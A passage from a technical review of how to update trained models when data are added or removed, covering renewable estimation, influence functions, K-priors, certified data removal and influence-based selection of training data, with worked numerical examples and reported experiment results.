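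Renewable estimation avoids this because it never fits a small batch on its own. After N observations from an unchanging source, the estimate is typically within about 1/√N of the true parameters, so later estimates move only a little. Replacing the old loss with a quadratic causes an error on the order of that movement squared. Luo and Song prove that, for any number of batches, the gap between their estimate and a fit to all the data shrinks as 1/N.

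They tested this with a five-parameter logistic regression and batches of 100 observations. The table shows how often nominal 95% confidence intervals contained the true coefficients.

| Number of batches | Averaged fits | Averaged fits, corrected | Renewable estimation | Fit to all the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 97% | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| 100 | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 68% | 90% | 95% | 95% |
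| 10,000 | 0% | 67% | 95% | 95% |

With 10,000 batches, renewable estimation took 6.5 seconds and the full fit took 343.5 seconds. Luo and Song call this 35 times faster, but the ratio of their times is 53. Nearly all of the difference in time between the methods came from loading the data. Computation alone took 4.7 seconds for renewable estimation and 7.0 seconds for the full fit.

They also analysed 23,184 car accidents in 84 monthly batches to find out what predicts a death. The final coefficients differed from those of a fit to all the data at once by at most about a fifth of a standard error.

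The intervals in the table are valid only if the data are checked once. Di Caterina, Pace and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient computation of mixture confidence sequences in generalized linear models*, applied renewable estimation to 5,000 batches of 20 observations and checked the interval after every batch. Ordinary 90% intervals excluded the true coefficient several times. Anyone who plans to act the first time an interval excludes zero needs the paper's wider intervals, which allow for repeated checking.

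The theory assumes that every batch comes from the same source. A coin that starts out fair and then produces only heads breaks this assumption. Renewable estimation gives log-odds of 1.43 after the 20 batches of heads, while retraining gives 1.61. The stored curvature was computed when heads were less likely, so it is too high, which makes the estimate too low.

### Sparse models

The quadratic has no linear term because the old gradients sum to zero at the previous estimate. A lasso penalty, λ times the sum of the parameters' absolute values, sets many coefficients to exactly zero. With this penalty, the loss gradients generally don't sum to zero, because their sum balances the penalty at the solution.

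Suppose that every batch contains the observations 2, 4 and 9, and that the average loss includes a penalty of |θ|. The penalty lowers the estimate from 5 to 4, and the estimate should stay at 4 because all the batches are the same. But if we leave out the gradient term, the quadratic treats 4 as the value that minimizes the old data's loss without the penalty, and the penalty then shrinks the estimate again. The estimate is 3.5 after two batches, 3 after three and 0 after nine.

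*Renewable Lasso without Batch-Number Constraints* (Gao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) shows that earlier sparse methods limited the number of batches because they left out this gradient term. Without it, the bound on the error after b batches contains a factor C^b, which grows exponentially, so the theory allows only about as many batches as the logarithm of the sample size. Including the gradient makes the factor a constant and requires storing only a few more vectors alongside the matrix.

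In simulations with 50 batches of 80 observations and 250 or 500 coefficients, their estimates were consistently closer to a full lasso fit than the older method's. The older method also improved as data arrived, even though the bound allows its error to grow. Both methods choose the penalty by testing predictions on the next batch, which probably prevents the runaway shrinkage in the example above. Ma, Lin and Gai (2021), in *A General Framework of Online Updating Variable Selection for Generalized Linear Models*, had claimed that an estimator without the gradient term needs no limit on the number of batches. Their result holds as the total sample size goes to infinity, whereas Gao and colleagues track the error at each batch.

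### From influence functions to elastic weight consolidation

Renewable estimation and influence functions replace the old data with the same quadratic, and differ only in how they treat the new loss. Let L_A be the summed loss on the added examples, with gradient g_A and Hessian H_A at θ̂. The aim is to minimise

½(θ − θ̂)ᵀ H (θ − θ̂) + L_A(θ)

If we replace L_A with its tangent at θ̂, the minimum is at θ̂ − H⁻¹g_A, which is the influence estimate. A quadratic approximation of L_A gives the Newton step, θ̂ − (H + H_A)⁻¹g_A. Renewable estimation uses L_A without approximating it. The table shows the results of all three methods for the coin and for the earlier classifier with a new class, when all the new examples are added at once.

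| Treatment of the new loss | Coin, 200 heads added | New class, 100 examples added |
|---|---|---|
| Tangent (influence function) | 4.00 | 10.75 |
| Quadratic (Newton step) | 1.33 | 9.52 |
| Exact (renewable estimation) | 1.48 | 0.57 |
| Retraining | 1.61 | −2.28 |

Fitting the new loss exactly removes most of the overshoot for the new class, but the model still gives that class a probability of 64% instead of 9%. The remaining error comes from the old data, because the quadratic still leaves out how the curvature of their loss increases away from θ̂.

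Continual learning, which trains one network on a series of tasks without losing its performance on the earlier ones, has the same problem. Elastic weight consolidation (Kirkpatrick et al., 2017) trains on the new task while penalising movement away from the old parameters. *Knowledge Adaptation as Posterior Correction* (Khan, 2025) writes this penalty as the quadratic above with only the diagonal of H. For a network with a million parameters, keeping only the diagonal means storing a million numbers instead of a trillion.

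The diagonal leaves out how a change in one parameter can offset a change in another. Suppose two parameters each have a curvature of 1, and the off-diagonal entry between them is 0.9. Raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1 then has a curvature of 0.2, because the effects nearly cancel. The diagonal gives 2, so the penalty for this change is ten times too strong. Raising both by 1 has a curvature of 3.8, but the diagonal still gives 2, so the penalty is too weak.

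### Keeping part of the past

Khan and Swaroop (2021), in *Knowledge-Adaptation Priors*, repair the quadratic by keeping some of the old inputs. Their method, K-priors for short, trains the updated model to match the old model's predictions on those inputs. It minimises

K(θ) = (sum over the kept inputs of the loss against the old predictions) + (δ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²

plus the loss on a new example, or minus the loss on an example to be removed. Additions and removals therefore differ only in a sign, as with influence functions, but the method minimises the whole objective instead of taking one step.

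When K(θ) uses all the old inputs, the result is exact for models such as logistic regression. The gradient for an old example is xᵢ(pᵢ − yᵢ), where pᵢ is the predicted probability and yᵢ the label. Replacing the label with the old prediction p̂ᵢ subtracts xᵢ(p̂ᵢ − yᵢ), which doesn't depend on the new parameters. These constants and the original penalty's gradient at θ̂, δθ̂, sum to zero because θ̂ minimized the original training loss. K(θ) therefore has the same gradient as that loss everywhere, not only near θ̂.

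If the method keeps only some of the inputs, the gradient is off by the sum of xᵢ(pᵢ − p̂ᵢ) over the discarded ones. This error is zero at θ̂ and grows as predictions on the discarded inputs change. Khan and Swaroop keep the examples with the largest p̂ᵢ(1 − p̂ᵢ), where the old model's predictions were least certain. Very few inputs may be enough if many are alike. In the coin model, a single stored toss with a weight of 100 gives exactly 1.61 after 200 heads. A single stored example with a weight of 1,000 would also give the exact answer for the new class.

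Experiments with K-priors compared accuracy after adaptation with accuracy after full retraining. In logistic regression on census data, with as little as 2% of the past data in memory, K-priors nearly matched the accuracy of retraining after adding about 160 examples to 1,450 or removing 100. A harder test, on a classifier that separates odd from even digits, added every image of a 9 to training data that had contained none, or removed every 8. When the 9s were added, K-priors came close to the accuracy of retraining, while the quadratic penalty did poorly because its curvature was out of date. When the 8s were removed, K-priors needed 5% of the past data to keep accuracy near 90%. Replay, which trains on the same remembered examples with their true labels, needed 10%.

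The results for larger networks are weaker. Khan and Swaroop added a random 10% of the CIFAR-10 images to a network trained on the other 90%, and a clear gap to retraining remained even with half of the past data in memory. Softening the old predictions improved the result. In a neural network, the gradient of each output changes with the parameters, so K-priors are not exact even with all the old inputs. Even if the updated network is as accurate as a retrained one, its parameters and individual predictions may differ.

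Khan's 2025 paper puts these methods into one framework, in which the model is a probability distribution over parameters instead of a single set of parameter values. The distribution contains a simple stand-in, such as a line or a quadratic, for the loss on each old example. An exact update minimises the sum of the expected loss on the new data, a penalty for moving away from the old distribution, and a correction. The correction is the expected difference between the actual loss and its stand-in, summed over all the old examples.

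Elastic weight consolidation leaves out the correction, while K-priors compute it for the examples in memory. Khan derives influence functions for removal by approximating the correction with a quadratic. His formula is a Newton step because it uses the Hessian without the removed example. For squared loss and a linear model, a distribution that stores the full curvature needs no correction, which is why recursive least squares can discard its data. For other models in this framework, storing more gives better stand-ins, so there is less to correct.

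### Certified removal

For an addition, the updated model only needs to be close to the retrained one. Removal for privacy requires more, because even a small trace can reveal that someone's record was in the data. Guo and colleagues give the example of a regression in which each training example has its own input feature, and a penalty keeps that feature's coefficient at zero unless the example is present. If removal shrinks the coefficient to 0.001, the parameters are almost right, but anyone who inspects them can tell that the example was in the data.

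They therefore define certified removal in terms of probabilities. Training includes randomness, so both the updated model and the retrained model are random. For any set of possible models, the probability that the updated model is in the set must be between e^−ε and e^ε times the probability that the retrained model is. With ε = 1, no outcome can be more than about 2.7 times as likely for one model as for the other. A weaker version allows this to fail with a small probability δ.

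Before anyone asks for a removal, the method adds a random linear term bᵀθ to the training loss, where each entry of b has a standard deviation of σ. To remove data, it takes a Newton step, which leaves a small gradient. The direction of this gradient could reveal something about the removed example, but the updated parameters are also the exact minimum for a slightly different b. If the gradient is small compared with σ, the two values of b are almost equally likely, so the parameters reveal very little about the example.

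Each removal leaves more gradient, so the method keeps a running total of upper bounds. It refits from scratch, with new noise, when the total exceeds

σε/√(2 ln(1.5/δ))

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.0001, this is about 0.23σ. More noise allows more removals but makes the model less accurate. On a million images of scenes, with inputs from a pretrained network, a classifier that could support over 10,000 removals was 83.3% accurate, compared with 88.6% for an ordinary one. Every user gets the less accurate model, even if nobody asks for a removal. A removal took 0.48 seconds, compared with 124 seconds for retraining.

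The bounds are also far above the actual remaining gradient, so the method refits much sooner than it needs to. Some examples use up the budget faster than others. Among handwritten 3s and 8s, oddly shaped digits required the largest updates and typical ones the smallest. Later methods still combine an update with calibrated noise, according to *Factor Decorrelation Enhanced Data Removal from Deep Predictive Models* (2025).

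The running total grows because each Newton step omits the gradient left by earlier ones. *Descent-to-Delete* (Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi, 2020) avoids this for convex models by continuing gradient descent on the changed dataset after each update. Suppose each change moves the minimum by at most d, and the training after it halves the distance to the minimum. Then the distance can never settle above d, however many changes follow. If the training instead cuts the distance to a tenth, it stays below about 0.11d. Neel and colleagues prove that neither the error nor the time per deletion has to grow with the length of the sequence. *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (Mercuri, Khraishi and colleagues, 2022) calls an accurate method "strong" if its update time grows at most logarithmically with the number of updates. Neel and colleagues still have to hide the remaining error, but they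 show that hiding it only in the published model takes less computation than hiding it in everything the algorithm stores.

An addition needs no noise, and if its error is too large, the developer can continue training on the old and new data. But if the same model must also support certified removal, any gradient left by an approximate addition counts towards the same budget as the gradient left by removals, because the guarantee compares the updated model with one retrained on the current data. The developer can either include the addition's leftover gradient in the running total or train until almost none of it remains.

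## Neural networks and the choice of data to add

Most of the formulas so far assume that training reaches the only minimum of a convex loss. Deep networks break this assumption in several ways, so researchers have to modify the formulas to get a usable answer, and the modified formulas estimate something other than the result of retraining.

### What fails in a deep network

A network with two weights shows most of the problems. It has two layers with one weight each, a and b, and predicts the product ab for every example. The loss is half the squared error, and the ten training observations average 4.

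Any pair of weights with a product of 4 is a minimum, such as 2 and 2 or 1 and 4, so two training runs can end with different parameters. At a = b = 2, all four entries of the average Hessian are 4. Raising one weight slightly and lowering the other by the same amount barely changes the product, so the curvature in that direction is zero. The Hessian is therefore singular (it has no inverse), so the influence formula is undefined.

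If training stops early, at a = b = 1, the network predicts 1 and the Hessian has 1s on the diagonal and −2s off it. This matrix is indefinite, meaning that the curvature is positive in some directions and negative in others. When both weights change equally, the curvature is −1. If a developer adds an observation of 9, the formula divides by this negative number and predicts that the output will fall by 1.6, even though 9 is far above the current output of 1.

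If training was stopped early, adding an observation and then finishing the training also changes the output through both the extra training and the new observation. Finishing the training on the old data alone would raise the output from 1 to 4. Finishing it with the new observation, 9, included would raise the output to 4.45, so the observation accounts for only 0.45 of the total change of 3.45.

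Randomness between training runs makes even the 0.45 hard to measure in a real network. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a small network on handwritten digits in two ways that differed only in the order of two images from the same class. One of the images had a high influence score when it came first and a much lower score when it came second.

They also point out that the average effect over runs isn't enough to decide which example matters more. Suppose that removing one example always raises accuracy by 0.1 points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and has no effect in the other nine, so the average effects are equal. A developer who will train only once should probably remove the first, but one who will train many times and keep the best model should remove the second. A developer deciding which of two examples to add faces the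 same choice.

### Damping and approximate curvature

The usual remedy for an indefinite Hessian is to replace it with the Gauss–Newton matrix, which has no negative curvature. In the two-weight network at a = b = 1, every entry of this matrix is 1, so the curvature is now 2 for equal changes in the weights and 0 for opposite changes.

Damping removes the remaining zero by adding a small number λ to the curvature in every direction. The formula then uses (G + λI)⁻¹ instead of H⁻¹, where G is the Gauss–Newton matrix and I is the identity. With a very small λ, the estimated effect of adding the 9 is a rise of 0.8, which at least has the right sign.

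In a direction with curvature c, damping keeps a fraction c/(c + λ) of the original step. With λ = 0.01, that is 99% for a curvature of 1, 50% for 0.01 and 1% for 0.0001. Damping therefore shrinks the step most where the old data contain little information, which is also where addition estimates overshoot most. This prevents enormous estimates for unfamiliar examples, but the size of those estimates then depends mainly on λ, which the researcher chooses.

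In their 2026 paper, Heo and colleagues set λ to 0.01 in one set of experiments and 0.5 in another. When they varied λ between 0.005 and 0.1, the rank correlations for their own method hardly changed, though the sizes of the estimates may have changed.

Large networks need further approximations, because G has as many entries as the full Hessian. EK-FAC, a common one, leaves out curvature between layers and builds each layer's matrix from two much smaller ones. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the full matrix has a trillion entries and the two small ones have a million each. EK-FAC then corrects the curvatures along the axes that the small matrices define.

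TRAK, the method of Park and colleagues, replaces the network with a linear approximation and projects the gradients onto a smaller number of random directions. In *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong*, Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) analysed the error from each step, mainly for models with fewer parameters than training examples. Both steps can cause large errors, and TRAK doesn't preserve the exact ranking of examples by influence, but it does separate highly influential examples from weakly influential ones.

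Reducing the number of dimensions distorts the size of the estimate more. In the analysis by Tong and colleagues, keeping k of d dimensions shrinks an example's estimated influence on its own prediction roughly in proportion to k/d. TRAK's full formula also divides by one minus the leverage, which is correct for removal, but an addition requires dividing by one plus the leverage. In practice TRAK usually omits this factor, which avoids correcting additions in the wrong direction but leaves the overestimate of their effect uncorrected.

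### What the damped formula approximates

In 2022, Bae and colleagues worked out which training problem the damped formula does approximate. They called its solution the proximal Bregman response function. It describes a model that responds to a change in the data while staying close to its present parameters and outputs. Their version removes an example. With the sign reversed to add an example z, the problem is to minimise

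(1/n)[D₁(θ) + … + Dₙ(θ)] + (1/n) ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖²

where Dᵢ measures how far the output for old example i has moved from its present value. For squared error, Dᵢ is half the squared change in the output. The present parameters θ̂ already minimise this objective when z is absent, however early the original training stopped. The model therefore has no reason to continue learning the old data.

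Unlike elastic weight consolidation, this objective compares outputs as well as parameters, so it is nearly the same as the K-priors objective with every old input in memory. An influence function is a one-step approximation to that objective.

In the two-weight network, the response and the retrained model differ noticeably:

| Method | Rise in output from adding the 9 |
|---|---|
| Retraining to a minimum, with and without the 9 | 0.45 |
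| Proximal response, negligible damping | 0.73 |
| Influence estimate, negligible damping | 0.80 |

The estimate is much closer to the proximal response than to retraining, but still 10% too high. Linear regression gives the same overshoot for an added example with a leverage of 1/10. The difference between adding and removing data therefore remains even when the estimate is compared with the proximal response.

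Bae and colleagues tested the effect of removing single training examples. For three small networks, the Pearson correlation between estimated and actual changes in test loss was between −0.11 and 0.03 when they retrained from scratch, and between 0.93 and 0.98 when they used the proximal response. In nearly all their networks, the linear approximation caused almost none of the gap between the estimates and retraining. This may not hold for additions, because a batch of unfamiliar examples can have much more leverage than one typical example among thousands.

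*Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), which studies how language models learn grammar, adopts this interpretation. It treats its scores as the trained model's response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a prediction of how the model would change if it were retrained without that sentence.

### Does further training suit the formula better?

Developers often add data to a large network by continuing to train it. This seems closer to the proximal response than retraining from scratch, since training starts from the current parameters. Continued training matches the proximal response well if the developer also penalises changes to the old outputs, as in the earlier test with inserted graph edges.

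Ordinary further training has no such penalty, and its result depends on how long it lasts. Suppose that the loss is quadratic, with curvature c in some direction, and that a new example adds a small constant term to the gradient in that direction. After gradient descent for a time t (the learning rate times the number of steps), this term has shifted the parameters by (1 − e^(−ct))/c times its size. The table compares this shift with three estimates for t = 100.

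| Curvature | Actual shift | Gradient step (t) | Influence function (1/c) | Damped, λ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 100 | 1 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 63 | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.0001 | 99.5 | 100 | 10,000 | 99 |

A plain gradient step works in the flat direction, where training has barely begun to level off, and an undamped influence function works in the steep direction. The damped formula is reasonable in all three directions if λ is about 1/t, so a developer who knows how long the further training will last could choose λ accordingly. This calculation is for a simple quadratic, though, and the curvature of a real network's loss changes during training.

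Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, tested estimates against the results of further training. They continued training a finished model on all its data, did the same with one example left out, and took the difference in output between the two runs, which removes the effect of training for longer. They also averaged over random orders of the data.

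For tabular, image and text models, gradient methods without a Hessian sometimes closely matched the results of further training at first, but became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions were steadier, but never as accurate as the gradient methods at their best. The gradient methods' decline is consistent with the quadratic calculation, in which curvature matters more as training goes on. The weak results for influence functions are harder to explain, and Wei and colleagues call them surprising.

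They also derive a correction for models that stopped training early. It takes the example's gradient and adds the change that further training on the old data would cause anyway. In the two-weight network, that training would shrink the error on the new 9 from 8 to 5. When the example is being added, the correction lowers the estimate from 0.80 to 0.50, much closer to the true 0.45. Their experiments don't test this correction because they use the standard formulas, and they all leave out an old example instead of adding a new one.

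The order of the data also matters in further training. *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) points out that influence functions use only the final model and can't distinguish the effects of data in pretraining (the first, general stage of training) from those in fine-tuning (a shorter, later stage). An example added in further training always comes after the original data, so it may affect the model more than it would have near the start of the original run, but the formula gives the same estimate for both cases.

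In *Under the Influence*, the most direct recent check for language models, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained GPT-2-type models on controlled splits of the data, with 68 million to 5.6 billion training tokens (pieces of words). They compared three approximations of the Hessian, for grammar and for factual knowledge. On average, high-influence examples were relevant to the model's output, but they didn't always contain the grammatical feature or fact in question. This gives some support for using influence to find useful kinds of text, but it doesn't establish how much a given batch would change the model.

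### Removing groups of similar examples

Choosing a batch of data to add requires estimating the effect of the whole batch, and summing the influences of individual examples is least reliable when the examples are similar. In *How to sketch a learning algorithm*, Gunn (2026) notes that summing may work for random changes to the data but fail in important cases, such as removing many closely related examples.

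Heo and colleagues designed their 2026 tests around this case. They used six pairs of datasets and models: logistic regression and a small network on handwritten digits, small networks on clothing images and two regression datasets, and ResNet-9, a larger image network, on CIFAR-10. For each pair, they built 50 groups of training examples. A group usually contained one random example and the 399 others with the most similar model predictions. They retrained the model from scratch without each group and measured the change in test loss.

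Adding the pairwise term, which comes from the curvature of the target function, improved the rank correlation for all six pairs, by up to 0.67. This is a large improvement, since the first-order correlation was near zero in the hardest cases. It suggests that much of the failure in networks comes from ignoring the overlap between similar examples, not only from non-convexity.

All these tests removed groups, and a correct ranking for removal can be wrong for addition. Suppose that the linear and pairwise terms for removing group A are 3 and 1, and those for group B are 2.5 and 2. Removing B raises the loss by 4.5, compared with 4 for A. But adding a new group with A's terms lowers the loss by 2, while adding one with B's terms lowers it by only 0.5, because the linear term changes sign and the pairwise term doesn't. The addition estimate is the difference between the two terms, so an error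 in either can matter more than it would for removal.

Gunn drops the assumption that influences add up. His method computes derivatives of the entire training run with respect to the examples' weights, up to several orders, and stores the results along random directions. It uses these to predict a model's output after any small group of examples is removed. Enough computation can make the error as small as desired if the higher-order terms shrink quickly, as they did in small experiments with a tiny language model. Gunn covers only deletion. The method could in principle estimate the effect of adding candidates that are known in advance, by including them in the original run with a weight of zero, but it could not do this for examples that arrive later.

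### Choosing instruction data for a language model

Heo and colleagues then used their addition formula to choose fine-tuning data for Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. The pool contained about 270,000 instruction examples, which show the model how to respond to requests. They first fine-tuned the model on a random 5% of the pool and used the resulting model to compute the influence scores. For each of seven tasks, they then used each method to choose 5% of the pool, or 13,534 examples. Finally, they fine-tuned the original model on the chosen examples.

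| How they chose the examples | GSM8K | HellaSwag | SQuAD | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summed first-order influence | 19.4 | 48.7 | 76.9 | 57.3 |
| At random | 46.8 | 56.5 | 75.8 | 63.0 |
| With the pairwise term | 52.7 | 63.4 | 79.9 | 66.9 |

GSM8K consists of short arithmetic word problems, HellaSwag tests common sense and SQuAD tests reading comprehension. Summed influence did worse than random choice on six of the seven tasks, although two of the differences were tiny. GSM8K alone accounts for more than two-thirds of the gap between the two averages. The pairwise term beat random choice on every task. But on GSM8K, two methods that look for examples similar to the task scored about 58, higher than any influence method.

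Near-duplicates can make a score meant to find helpful data do worse than chance. Suppose the pool contains many near-copies of example A, each with an estimated benefit of 1, and many near-copies of example B, each with an estimated benefit of 0.82. A developer who wants ten examples and ranks each one by its individual score will choose ten As, with a total predicted benefit of 10. But the model will already have learned much of what is in the second A from the first.

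Now suppose the pairwise interaction is 0.1 between two As or between two Bs, and zero between an A and a B. The first A adds 0.95 to the predicted benefit, once half of its interaction with itself is subtracted. The second A adds 0.85 and the third 0.75. The first B adds 0.77, so it is chosen before the third A. Choosing the best remaining example at each step gives six As and four Bs, with a predicted benefit of 6.68, compared with only 5 for ten As.

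Heo and colleagues observed this collapse in small networks trained on images of digits and clothing. When they used first-order scores to choose a small number of examples, the choices came mostly from a few classes, and the resulting models did worse than models trained on random subsets. When they added the pairwise term, the choices covered the classes about as evenly as random ones.

These experiments test how well influence scores select data, not how well they predict the effect of adding it. In the language-model experiment, the final model was trained only on the chosen examples, without the random 5% used to compute the influence scores. In the image experiments, the model that scored the candidates had already been trained on them. Redundancy also does more harm when a model is trained on the subset alone. If the subset has no images of some digit, a classifier trained only on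 it can't learn to recognize that digit, whereas adding the same subset to old data that already cover the digit would mostly waste the budget.

The estimated sizes would probably be wrong in the language-model experiment. If the random 5% counts as the old data, the chosen examples would double the dataset. By the 1 + k/n rule, the estimated shift would then be about twice the true one, even for typical examples. The pairwise term grows with the square of the shift, so its estimate would be about four times the true value. These errors would make a prediction of the loss inaccurate, but when selecting data, they may only make the method favour variety more strongly.

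### Choosing robot demonstrations

CUPID, a method by Agia and colleagues, is closer to actually adding training data, because it adds the chosen demonstrations to the old ones. It starts with a robot policy, a model that chooses the robot's actions and has learned by imitating people.

How well the policy imitates people doesn't reliably show whether it will complete a task. Agia and colleagues therefore use the expected return J as the target function, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as −1. They can't differentiate J directly, because it depends on how the world responds to the robot. Instead, they run the policy several times and use an identity from reinforcement learning:

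∇J = the average over runs of (return × sum of ∇ log-probability of each action taken)

Combining this with the inverse Hessian and a demonstration's gradient gives the demonstration's add-one-in influence. The influence is high if adding the demonstration would make the actions in successful runs more likely and those in failed runs less likely.

In one experiment, a real robot had to tuck a recycling bin under a shelf-like receptacle. Two-thirds of the demonstrations slid the bin and the rest picked it up first. The researchers then redistributed the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The original policy always slid the bin and failed every time. CUPID linked these failures to the sliding demonstrations and favoured the others, and the resulting policies succeeded in 84% to 88% of attempts. Each rate comes from 25 attempts, so its standard error is about seven percentage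 points, which is small compared with the improvement.

In another task, tying a figure-8 knot, CUPID improved the success rate by 38%, averaged over removing old demonstrations and adding new ones. Combining influence with a measure of demonstration quality helped further on this task and in simulation. The combination did worse on the bin task, because the quality measure penalised the more varied pick-up demonstrations, which were the ones the robot needed.

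CUPID uses TRAK to approximate influence, so its scores are better suited to separating very helpful demonstrations from harmful ones than to predicting exact gains. Agia and colleagues need only the ranking, which stabilized after 25 to 100 simulated runs of the policy, depending on the task. They report the success of the final policies but don't compare the predicted change in success with the actual change. They choose the demonstrations with the highest individual scores and acknowledge that ignoring interactions between them can limit the gains when the chosen set is large.

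### Scoring examples without labels

An example's gradient depends on its label, which is still unknown in active learning. *Goal-Oriented Influence-Maximizing Data Acquisition for Learning and Optimization* (Yao, Dumitrascu and colleagues, 2026) presents GOIMDA, a method that uses the expected influence, which averages the first-order estimate over the possible labels.

The average requires a probability for each label. The model's own predictions are unsuitable because they would give every candidate a score of zero. Suppose a logistic regression gives an example with inputs x a 70% chance of having the label 1. The gradient is −0.3x if the label is 1 and 0.7x if it is 0, so the expected gradient is 0.7 × (−0.3x) + 0.3 × 0.7x = 0. The terms cancel in the same way for every other candidate.

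Yao and colleagues instead train a separate group of networks on different subsamples of the labelled data and average their predictions. If the average probability of label 1 is 0.9 and the model's is 0.7, the expected gradient is (0.7 − 0.9)x = −0.2x. The score is large when the model's prediction differs from the average and reducing the difference would improve the target.

An example with a score of zero may still be worth labeling. The first-order effects of its two possible labels cancel in the average, but either label would move the parameters, and the squared terms in a second-order estimate would not cancel. The method can therefore miss an example that the model and the other networks are equally unsure about.

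They compared GOIMDA with random choice and BALD, which selects examples for which predictions differ between randomly altered versions of the network. The table gives the median number, over four runs, of labelled digits needed to reach each level of accuracy.

| Test accuracy | GOIMDA | BALD | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 108 | 109 | 150 |
| 90% | 422 | 445 | 901 |
| 95% | 1,150 | 1,589 | 4,522 |

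GOIMDA performed about as well as BALD at first but needed 28% fewer labels to reach 95%. It also did better on handwritten letters, but the two performed similarly on film reviews. The networks for BALD had extra dropout layers, which randomly switch off parts of the network, so the comparison also reflects a difference in the networks.

GOIMDA retrains after every new label, so an error in one estimate affects only that choice. Labelling a batch at a time would need less retraining, but Yao and colleagues warn that the examples with the best individual scores can be redundant. A batch chosen by those scores would have the same problem with near-duplicates as the instruction data.
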